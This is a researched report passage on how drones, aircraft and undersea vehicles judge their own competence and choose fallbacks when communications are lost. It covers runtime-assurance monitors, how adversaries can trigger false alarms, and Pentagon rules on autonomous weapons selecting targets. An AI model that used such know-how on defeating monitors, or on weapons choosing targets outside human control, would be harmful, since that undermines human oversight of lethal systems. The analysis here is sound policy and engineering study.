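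Ren and colleagues (2023) took another approach in *Robots That Ask for Help*, using conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Engineers run the software on, say, 99 test cases whose correct answers they know, and record how highly it rated the correct answer in each. They discard the nine lowest ratings and use the next lowest as a cut-off. In a new case, the software keeps every answer it rates at or above the cut-off. The correct answer will be among them at least 90 per cent of the time, on average, if the new cases resemble the test cases.

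In one system, a language model proposes several next steps and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. The robot carries out the remaining step, or asks a person if several remain. A robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave might ask whether its user means the metal or the plastic one. A robot without communications would have to guess or stop. Conformal prediction's guarantee is also weakest when conditions change, which is often when a drone loses its link.

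Israelsen and colleagues describe work by Guyer and Dietterich that applies conformal prediction to a machine's total reward. The method gives a calibrated probability that this reward will fall within a range the user has chosen. The machine could act on that probability alone, without asking a person.

Later work has used similar statistics to detect failures while a robot is working. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) uses only successful runs to set an alarm for robots that learn from demonstrations. This suits expensive vehicles because nobody has to crash them to collect data, but the alarm may also go off when something is merely unusual. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) instead trains a detector on signals inside the robot's control model during both successes and failures, and tests it on tasks it was not trained on. These detectors could work without a communications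 link, but the vehicle would still need a safe action to take when the alarm went off.

### DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme may be the largest American effort on this problem. DARPA announced it in January 2019 in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships*. The programme aimed to develop learning systems that continuously assess their own performance in changing, time-critical situations and report it to their human teammates.

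Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car can distinguish people from objects with 90 per cent accuracy in such conditions, and has done so more than 1,000 times. The second has 99 per cent accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. The passenger would be wise to choose the second car, because if it made one error in 99 attempts, its true error rate is probably below 6 per cent, well under the first car's 10 per cent. A competence estimate would be much less useful without the number of attempts it is based on.

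DARPA awarded the main contracts in September and October 2019, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. Raytheon BBN received $6 million, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging $5.4 million, BAE Systems $4.9 million and SRI International $4.7 million. Universities also took part, and UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* describes research on how robots can model the competence of their own perception software.

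DARPA's call for proposals, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, divided the work into four parts, with three years planned for research and one for demonstrations. The machine would record the conditions it had met, identify its own strategies and what they depended on, and combine this information into statements about its competence that people could understand. The developers would then demonstrate the result on military vehicles or other Pentagon equipment.

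BAE Systems worked with MIT on software called MindfuL. Its first release could detect when a system had entered an environment it was not trained for, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. BAE's obstacle-distance monitor, which Planer and Sierchio describe, came later, in the programme's second year. DARPA asked its contractors to measure four things, and BAE's results were as follows.

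| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the system finds the conditions that affect competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicts the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for the spread of likely strategies |
| Fidelity | Whether it predicts performance accurately | 80% with a few broad conditions, 99% with the full set |
| Reliability | How often the machine meets the operator's requirements | No figure |

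These impressive numbers come from images made in the same simulator that supplied the training images, so they don't show how the monitor would cope with a kind of fog or damage that the simulator left out.

Fidelity is also hard to interpret. Planer and Sierchio measured it with the Brier score, where lower is better, but don't explain how they turned it into a percentage. If they subtracted the score from one, a system that always answered "50 per cent" would get 75 per cent. A fidelity of 80 per cent would then be only slightly better than knowing nothing, while 99 per cent would be excellent.

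Reliability matters most for a drone that has lost contact. Planer and Sierchio give the example of an operator who requires a car to detect 99 per cent of obstacles in time in sunny weather. The software would estimate whether the network could meet this requirement and suggest an alternative if it could not. They name reliability and control of drone swarms as focuses of future work.

DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete.

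### Estimates meant for human partners

DARPA designed CAML mainly to help people decide how to use machines. Its announcement describes a machine's inability to communicate its competence as a problem in its own right, and Zhou asked when people should supervise a machine and which machine they should choose. A vehicle that has lost its link can't report anything, so the programme isn't direct evidence that such a vehicle could manage alone.

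Parts of CAML's work could still help a vehicle that has lost communications. Another goal in its call for proposals was for machines to control their own behaviour to suit the conditions. Planer and Sierchio's software can send its suggestion to "the operator or ML agent itself", and it needs a communications link only to reach the operator. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, however, calculates scores to inform people, and its designers deliberately kept those scores separate from the machine's choice of actions.

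Tests with people suggest that such reports are useful. Israelsen and colleagues describe a study in which 255 online participants approved or cancelled the doughnut truck's deliveries. Those who saw scores for both the likely outcome and the quality of the plan did significantly better than the others.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 participants guide a simulated robot to a goal past craters and debris. They could let it drive itself, drive it by hand or abort. Before each task, the robot ran 100 simulations and, in some conditions, reported its confidence in words. Participants had significantly fewer failures with these reports than without them, and aborted more often. The reports didn't significantly increase their trust in the robot's capability and reliability.

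The payment scheme in that study shows how much the decision depends on the stakes. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for failing or 3 for aborting. Leaving aside the small cost of driving by hand, $V = 5$, $L = 0$ and $F = 2$, so they should have continued whenever the chance of success exceeded 0.40. The threshold for the expensive drone in the earlier example is 0.76.

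People can also use a rough report well, because they can look at the map and decide for themselves. The 2022 study labelled every score from 0.25 to 0.75 "good". If the score is based on the plain probability of success, a 0.70 chance gives a score of 0.40 and a 0.85 chance gives 0.70, so a drone would report "good" confidence in both cases. A crew could respond by looking more closely. A cut-off drone that needs a 0.76 chance of success to continue should turn back in the first case and go on in the second, so its estimate has to be accurate enough to distinguish them.

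## Choosing a safe fallback when nobody can be asked

A drone that correctly stops its task still needs a fallback, and without a communications link nobody can choose one for it. Engineers have a well-developed method for this called runtime assurance. A monitor checks a complex controller during operation and switches to a simpler, verified one before the vehicle breaks a safety limit. The method works well when engineers can specify a safe alternative, which is much harder over enemy territory than on a road.

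### How runtime assurance works

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in a 2001 paper. According to Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under him, it switches between a high-performance control system and a high-assurance one to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, building several versions of a program can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how they fit together. A simple, reliable core that handles the critical functions matters more.

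The design has four parts:

1. The main controller does the task. It may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify.
2. The monitor compares the vehicle's state, and the main controller's next command, with the safety limits.
3. The switching condition determines whose command reaches the motors.
4. The backup controller does something simple enough to verify thoroughly, such as braking or climbing.

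Hobbs, Mote and colleagues emphasise in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the monitor needs no information about how the main controller works. Engineers can therefore retrain the neural network without repeating the safety proof. They still need some confidence in the network, because if it kept running into the limits, the vehicle would be safe but unable to do its job.

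### When to switch

A vehicle can obey every limit and still be doomed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. They therefore count a state as safe only if the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on:

$$S = \{x : \phi_b(t, x) \in C \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

Here $C$ is the set of states that break no limit, and $\phi_b(t, x)$ is the state the vehicle reaches if the backup controls it for time $t$, starting from $x$. At each step the software predicts where the main controller's command would take the vehicle. The command goes through if the predicted state is in $S$, and otherwise the backup takes over. A vehicle that starts in $S$ then never leaves it, because the backup can always keep it there.

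Suppose a small helicopter drone flies at 20 m/s straight towards a border it must not cross, and its backup brakes at 4 m/s². If the system takes half a second to react, the drone must switch while its distance $d$ from the border still satisfies

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking. That gives 10 m for the reaction and 50 m for the braking. If the monitor waited until the border was 40 m away, the drone would cross it at about 13 m/s with its brakes fully on.

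| Situation | Distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s, as above | 60 m |
| The drone has slowed to 10 m/s | 17.5 m |
| 20 m/s, but a tailwind cuts braking to 3 m/s² | 77 m |
| 20 m/s, but the position may be 300 m wrong | 360 m |

The proof therefore depends on the braking and position figures used in it. Engineers can allow for a known range of errors by keeping the vehicle farther from the limit. But spoofing can invalidate the calculation, because a drone 50 m from the border may compute that it has 500 m left.

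An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup manoeuvre has to end in something it can keep doing. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle. At 40 m/s in a 45-degree bank, an aeroplane has a turning radius of about 160 m, so it must start turning at least that far from the border. The software can simulate the manoeuvre during the flight and check that it ends in a safe circle. If a later simulation shows no safe path, the aeroplane can follow the last path that passed.

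### Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet (5,200 m) to under 8,000 feet (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. At about the third call the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground.

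Auto GCAS is runtime assurance with a human as the main controller. Its recovery is always a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. The system uses a digital terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would take if the recovery started now, and it starts the recovery when that path, with a small buffer, touches the ground. This matters because flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

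By autumn 2010, testers had made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. The system entered service in late 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, now credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. In 2022, The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* quoted a count of 15 people and 11 F-16s.

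The difference probably comes from the F-22, a stealth fighter with its own version of the software. The Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Three F-22 pilots and a second person in one two-seat F-16 would account for the difference. The record is impressive on either count. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

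The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground from various angles and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded from this that a recovery starting less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not bother an alert pilot.

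"Do no harm" also means that Auto GCAS must not act if a part it depends on has failed. With a faulty inertial navigation system, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS also relies on GPS, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V that didn't yet have the system crashed into the sea. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence, because Auto GCAS could not have worked if the mission computer had failed.

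Switching off a faulty safety monitor makes sense in a fighter because the pilot is usually conscious and can fly the aircraft. A drone that has lost communications has no pilot to take over, so switching off its monitor would leave the unverified controller flying it unchecked. The drone needs a different fallback for when its monitor fails.

### A taxiing aircraft that checks its camera software

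DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme applied runtime assurance to vehicles that depend on learned software. One team, from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, worked with an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the network may be wrong in other light or weather because engineers trained it on a finite set of images. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues searched for such errors in a flight simulator and retrained the network on what they found. This removed several kinds of failure but couldn't guarantee that none were left.

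The Collins team instead assumed that the network would sometimes fail. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that also estimate the distance from the centre line, using conventional software that engineers can verify.

| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity | Normally |
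| Computer vision | Detects the edges of the painted line | GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | Both of the others are missing |

A separate program compares these estimates with the safety limits and makes the aircraft proceed normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training images. If the images resemble them again after an intervention, the aircraft can resume.

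To test the design, the team deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it in the simulator at 4 pm. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They did the same at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images. Cofer gives no figure for how often the monitors missed an error, so the tests are evidence that the design can work, but they don't establish how reliable it is.

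He also raises what may be the biggest problem with the approach, which is whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are simpler than the software being monitored. They can do this for a taxiway, because the line is painted, a map shows the runway, and stopping is safe. But if image software labels a truck as a missile launcher, a monitor able to detect the mistake might have to be as complex as the software itself. Runtime assurance is much better at keeping a drone from hitting the ground or leaving a boundary than at checking whether it has identified an object correctly.

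Later work has relaxed some of the simplifying conditions. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a demonstration in which an aircraft had to avoid another in flight. A backup planner would take over if the neural network, which the team had again deliberately made defective, chose a dangerous path. However, the system got the other aircraft's position from that aircraft's own radio broadcasts, which an enemy aircraft is unlikely to make. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) returns to the taxiing task in simulation and applies conformal prediction to the camera software, so that a safety filter can account for several possible positions.

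### Why a drone can't pull over

When a self-driving car's sensors seem unreliable, it can usually slow down and stop at the side of the road. Stopping there carries some risk, but other drivers try to avoid the car, somebody will come to collect it, and nobody is trying to capture it. The mathematical condition above also requires the backup to keep the vehicle safe from then on. A parked car comes close to meeting that requirement, but a drone over enemy territory can't, because its fuel will run out and somebody may be shooting at it.

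Returning to base is the usual choice, but an enemy could jam a drone and follow it home by radar to find the base. This matters little for an airbase whose location is already public, but it could put a small team launching from a field in serious danger. The team can program the drone to land several kilometres away, but they then have to go out and fetch it.

A drone that loiters may regain its link, but it also gives the enemy more time to target it. If each minute of circling carries a 2 per cent chance of being shot down, the risk is 18 per cent over ten minutes and 33 per cent over twenty. Waiting is therefore much more attractive on the friendly side of the front, and a drone might do better to fly back there first.

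If the drone lands, the enemy may capture it, much as Iran obtained an almost intact RQ-170. The drone can erase its memory before touching down, but the enemy could still study its sensors and airframe. It could crash deliberately instead, but that might hurt someone on the ground, and every false alarm would destroy an aircraft.

Continuing the mission avoids all these problems, but nobody can correct a software error. An unarmed drone may hit another aircraft or stray across a border. An armed one may hit the wrong people, so its permission to fire needs separate limits.

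The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) recommends designing autonomous systems so that people or other machines can tell when a system is working outside its "envelope of competence" and take appropriate action. In a contested area, the main difficulty is deciding which action is appropriate.

### One aircraft, four conditions

In this worked example, an unarmed aeroplane is photographing roads 60 km from its recovery field. It cruises at 25 m/s, stores its pictures on board and has no communications link in any of the cases below. A commander might reasonably choose other fallbacks.

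| Condition | Fallback | Reason | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the link is lost | Finish the planned route within a time limit, then return by a route chosen to hide the base | The aircraft works, and analysts can check the pictures later | Air defences may have moved since take-off |
| Link and GPS are lost | Stop the task and fly towards friendly territory by camera and inertial sensors, then circle there | The position error grows with distance, and jamming usually weakens on the way back | Friendly forces may not recognise it |
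| Link is lost and perception is unreliable | Stop acting on what the image software reports, keep taking pictures and return by GPS at a safe height | The aircraft can still navigate, and the pictures may still be useful | Losing GPS as well would leave only inertial sensors |
| Link is lost and fuel is low | Return at once by the shortest acceptable route, or go to a nearer landing site chosen before take-off | Every other option disappears when the fuel runs out | The short route may cross defended ground |

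In the first case the aircraft can continue because its mistakes are easy to correct. If its software labels a truck as a missile launcher, an analyst can look at the picture after the flight and correct the label. But if the aircraft uses its own labels to decide where to fly next, it might spend the flight following a truck and miss the launcher.

With the usual drift of visual odometry, the aircraft in the second case would arrive about 600 m off target. That is accurate enough to reach friendly territory but not to land on a runway, so the aircraft should aim for a wide area where it is likely to regain GPS or its link.

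The switching condition also works for fuel. The aircraft should turn back while it still has enough fuel to get home with some to spare, as under PX4's distance-aware rule. However, a false GPS position can make this calculation wrong by making home seem nearer than it is.

Several conditions can occur at once, and their fallbacks may conflict. An aircraft low on fuel needs the shortest route back, but it may need a longer one to hide its base. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, so it might cross a forbidden boundary while pulling up to avoid the ground. They also describe designs that account for all the dangers together, which can find better manoeuvres but cost more and take longer to build.

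Engineers can look for such conflicts before the flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a neural network controlling formation flight, with a backup to prevent both collisions and boundary violations. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes an onboard system that manages risk for small civil drones on the same principles. For a military version, commanders would also have to decide how much weight to give to capture and to revealing the base.

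### Vessels and undersea vehicles

Undersea vehicles have worked with little contact for decades, and their fallbacks are often simple. Many can stop their motors and float up, sometimes after dropping a weight, and then send a distress signal by satellite. In shallow water, some can settle on the bottom and wait.

These fallbacks work partly because the sea is large and mostly empty and the vehicles are slow. Near a hostile coast, the enemy may see and capture a vehicle that surfaces, and the owners may never find one that stays hidden on the bottom.

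Inspection missions by autonomous underwater vehicles still rely on plans that people write beforehand, and these cope poorly with unexpected events, according to Aubard, Quijano and colleagues (2024) in *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*. They propose behaviour trees, which arrange checks and tasks in a branching order. The software runs through the tree repeatedly, so a check near the top, such as one on the battery, can interrupt a task lower down. Engineers can also verify the tree before the mission. They demonstrated this on a simulated pipeline inspection. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes monitors that flag unfamiliar sensor data. His group evaluated them on several systems, including an underwater vehicle.

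In mine hunting, people have kept control of disposal. In 2016, according to the Defense Science Board, an autonomous undersea vehicle searched for mines, but a crewed ship in the minefield steered a separate vehicle to dispose of them. A wrong detection in the search wastes some time, but people can check it before anything explodes.

Experience with undersea vehicles supports the claim that cut-off vehicles need some autonomy. It supports self-assessment less strongly, because undersea vehicles have mostly managed with fixed plans and simple fallbacks in places where failures seldom hurt anyone.

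A surface vessel that stops its engine will drift. A one-knot current would carry it about 44 km in a day, perhaps into a shipping lane or enemy waters. Anchoring works only where the water is shallow enough, and holding position with the engine uses fuel. A stationary boat is also fairly easy to board. Heading slowly for open water away from traffic may be a better fallback, if the vessel can still detect other ships.

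### False alarms

As with the navigation filter's threshold, reducing a monitor's false alarms usually makes it miss more real dangers. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift. Lift doors should almost never fail to detect a person standing between them, and if they jam open by mistake, people can take the stairs. But one pilot thought a single unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots turn the system off.

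If a monitor checks once a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, a two-hour flight has a 51 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring three alarms in a row would practically eliminate the random ones, but it would delay the response by two seconds. The drone approaching the border at 20 m/s would then have to switch at 100 m instead of 60 m. Requiring three alarms also wouldn't help with fog, which could trigger an alarm at every check for an hour.

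An enemy can also cause false alarms. Jamming can trigger a return, and smoke or a bright light aimed at the camera might lower the image software's confidence. If this turned back 30 drones out of 100, the commander would lose 30 missions without the enemy shooting down a single drone. The commander might then disable the monitors, much as the pilot predicted for Auto GCAS, and the remaining drones would fly without them.

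Designers can limit the damage with hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for stopping and resuming. A drone might fall back when its estimated chance of success drops below 0.70 and resume only when it rises above 0.85, so that small fluctuations don't make it switch back and forth. Designers can also make the drone hold the fallback for a set time, but an enemy can exploit this. If each alarm holds the drone back for five minutes, a ten-second burst of jamming every five minutes would keep it away with the jammer on only 3 per cent of the time. It is probably better for the drone to resume when the evidence improves, as the taxiing aircraft does when its camera images look familiar again.

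Graded fallback reduces the loss from each false alarm. Take the expensive drone from the competence example, for which success is worth 10, failure −40 and returning to base −2. Suppose it could instead photograph the target from farther away, which is worth 5. If its true chance of success is 0.95, continuing is worth 7.5 on average. An enemy who provokes it into returning to base deprives its owner of 9.5 points, but only 2.5 if the drone backs off instead. The drone can also be more cautious, because backing off is better than continuing whenever the chance of success is below 0.90.

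Independent monitors can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each of three monitors raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases and misses a real danger in 10 per cent. If the drone acts only when at least two agree, false alarms fall to about 0.03 per cent and missed dangers to about 3 per cent. This assumes the monitors fail independently, but an enemy will look for something that affects several at once. Fog or smoke could blind both the taxiing network and the computer-vision monitor, because both use camera images. The taxiing system also selects one monitor by its estimated accuracy instead of taking a vote. This works well when GPS fades, but a spoofed receiver may report a small error, and the system might then keep using it.

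Software can also learn when to switch. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) treats switching as a decision problem and trains a program to solve it by trial and error. In the paper's experiments, the trained program consistently did better than a rule engineers wrote by hand. But the safety argument for Simplex depends on a switching rule simple enough to verify, and a learned one may not be. A learned rule may also fail against an enemy who provokes alarms, unless its training included such an enemy.

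## What a cut-off weapon is permitted to do

An armed drone that loses contact needs a way home and limits on when it may fire. For the US military, these limits come mainly from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2012 version had a specific rule for lost communications. The Pentagon dropped that rule when it reissued the directive in January 2023, and the remaining limits are less direct.

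### The 2012 rule

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and track candidates, time its shot and steer itself to the target. A drone that loses its link in the last seconds of flight is therefore still semi-autonomous if it uses its camera to home in on a vehicle its operator selected.

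The Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012. That version required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if its communications were degraded or lost, "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised human operator had not already selected. The department kept this sentence in a later version, probably the one of May 2017.

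This restriction applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, so it was never a general ban on machines choosing targets. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human somewhere in the decision to fire. He was wrong, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Within a week of the directive's release, critics had noticed that it did not require this. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote that the directive presumed the United States would develop, deploy and use autonomous weapons.

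### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier versions, omits the lost-communications sentence. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), described the core of the directive as unchanged. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, annotated the changes he considered most significant and did not mention this one.

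| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses its link | It must not select and engage new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| "Specific target group" | Not defined | A particular formation, but not a type or model |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends an unmanned vehicle | Needs senior review | Exempt if it targets only equipment |

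The drafters may have thought the sentence redundant. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 directive requires senior review for any weapon with such a mode unless an exemption applies.

But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its makers intend it to do, whereas the 2012 rule covered what it does when something goes wrong. That rule required designers to consider specifically whether a jammed drone might pick a new target. This question now falls under a general duty to test weapons against realistic enemy countermeasures and to minimise failures. The directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that this list repeats the one from 2012. However, Scharre points out that "minimising" failures now means reducing unintended attacks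 to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. News coverage up to early December mentions no new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, though the Pentagon could have issued an update without publishing it. It revised its targeting doctrine that way in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

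### Weapons approved to choose for themselves

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, that its design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, and that its testing covers enemy action.

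The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 wording, the reviewing officials had to request a waiver together. Scharre reads the new wording as allowing any one of them to request one.

A weapon that picks its own targets after losing contact is not forbidden if senior officials approved that behaviour beforehand or waived the review.

The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles covers "operator-supervised" weapons, which must let an operator step in and stop an attack. Under the 2012 rules, exempt weapons of this kind had to be in the same place as people, who could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Scharre notes that the military can now put one on an unmanned vessel without special approval. The operator can then stop it only through the communications link, and the directive has no specific instruction for what the weapon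 should do if jamming cuts that link. If the weapon stops firing, an enemy can disarm the vessel by jamming the link, but letting it continue without supervision is hard to reconcile with the terms of the exemption.

### A loitering munition that finds the scene changed

A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that carries a camera and can circle over an area before it dives. Suppose an operator selects a missile launcher parked beside a farm, and the commander approves the attack. A jammer then cuts the operator's link to the munition when it is 12 minutes from the launcher.

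| On arrival | Did an operator select this target? | Position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher is where it was, with nobody near | Yes | The munition may attack, within its limits |
| The launcher has gone, and another of the same model is there | No | Only a weapon approved as autonomous may attack |
| A launcher of the same model is 2 km away | Perhaps | Depends on whether it is the same one |
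| The launcher is where it was, with a bus beside it | Yes | Depends on the limits set before launch |

The 2023 directive settles the second case fairly clearly, because a particular model of vehicle doesn't count as a specific target group. Scharre considers this definition the directive's most significant clarification. Without it, a manufacturer could have argued that an operator who selected "launchers of this model" had selected all of them.

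The third case gets harder with every minute out of contact. The directive classes homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected target will be in view when the seeker switches on. If the launcher can drive at speed $v$, then after time $t$ it could be anywhere within an area of

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

A launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 1.4 km² after one minute and about 200 km² after twelve. If there is one similar vehicle for every 20 km², a munition that searched the whole area would come across an average of 0.07 of them in the smaller area and ten in the larger. Software that then attacks the most likely match is in effect choosing a target, even though an operator chose one at the start. A designer can avoid this by limiting the search to the original spot and having the munition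 abort the attack if the launcher has left.

In the last case nobody disputes which target the operator chose. The old lost-communications rule would have allowed the attack, because it governed only which targets a weapon could engage, not whether an approved attack still made sense. The clause on limits is more useful here because it requires a weapon that can't complete an attack within the constraints its commander intended to either terminate the attack or get further input from the operator. With the link down, it has to terminate. But this protects the people on the bus only if somebody made the absence of bystanders a condition before launch and the munition can detect a bus.

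The law of war also applies. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States never ratified that treaty, but it accepts the underlying principle of proportionality. But the commander can't see the bus, and the munition isn't a person with legal duties, so the change in the scene isn't apparent to anyone who could act on it. The legal question is therefore probably whether the commander could have foreseen both the jamming and the bus at launch, and what precautions would have been practical then.

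### Whether a cut-off weapon should select targets

Some military writers argue that weapons must be able to select their own targets when communications are denied. An enemy will place jammers near whatever is worth attacking. Launchers and air-defence radars move often, so a crew may not find them before the link fails. If a weapon can attack only targets an operator has already picked, jamming protects every target the crew hasn't found yet, and an opponent who accepts fewer restrictions will have an advantage.

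This argument holds only for mobile targets that nobody has located beforehand. An operator can select a bridge or a runway before take-off, or a vehicle moments before losing contact with the weapon. The argument also shows only that restraint has a military disadvantage, not that the weapon would choose its targets well.

The April 2026 targeting doctrine suggests that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV reports that the reasons it gives are the speed of warfare and rivals' progress in AI, so lost links aren't the main official reason for wanting such weapons. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both may be accurate, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine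 is about the future.

Opponents of autonomous weapons argue instead that human judgement matters most when nobody can exercise it later. An operator can cancel an approved attack while the link works, but not after it fails. The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It wants the rest to operate under human supervision, with people able to intervene in time and switch them off, which is impossible without a link. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic concluded that the 2023 directive could help create autonomous weapons when it should control them.

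### Limits set before launch

A third position is that people can exercise enough judgement beforehand by restricting where a weapon may attack, for how long and against what. Both sides accept part of this. The Red Cross wants rules that include such limits, and Scharre interprets the 2023 directive as ruling out autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

A time limit works by restricting how far the scene can change after the last human look. Suppose civilian vehicles arrive near a target at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives within $t$ minutes is

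$$1 - e^{-t/120}$$

This is 8 per cent over ten minutes and 39 per cent over an hour. A commander might accept the first figure and reject the second. The time limit is also hard for an enemy to defeat, because the munition needs only an onboard clock to enforce it.

Limits on area are less robust, because a munition with spoofed GPS could attack a village the commander had deliberately left outside the boundary.

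Limiting a weapon to one type of target works better when little else in the area resembles that type. Warships are easy to distinguish in a stretch of sea closed to other traffic. Trucks on a public road are much harder to tell apart, since soldiers and farmers may drive the same model. Under the directive, a weapon that attacks any target of a given type is still autonomous, however tightly its commander limits it. Those limits can help the weapon pass the senior review but don't exempt it from review.

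### What self-assessment can settle

A munition could estimate how likely it is to have recognised its target correctly. The usefulness of that estimate depends heavily on whether a person has already selected a target. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary trucks for launchers. If it searches an area with one launcher and 200 trucks, it will flag an average of 0.95 launchers and two trucks, so a flagged vehicle has only about a 32 per cent chance of being a launcher.

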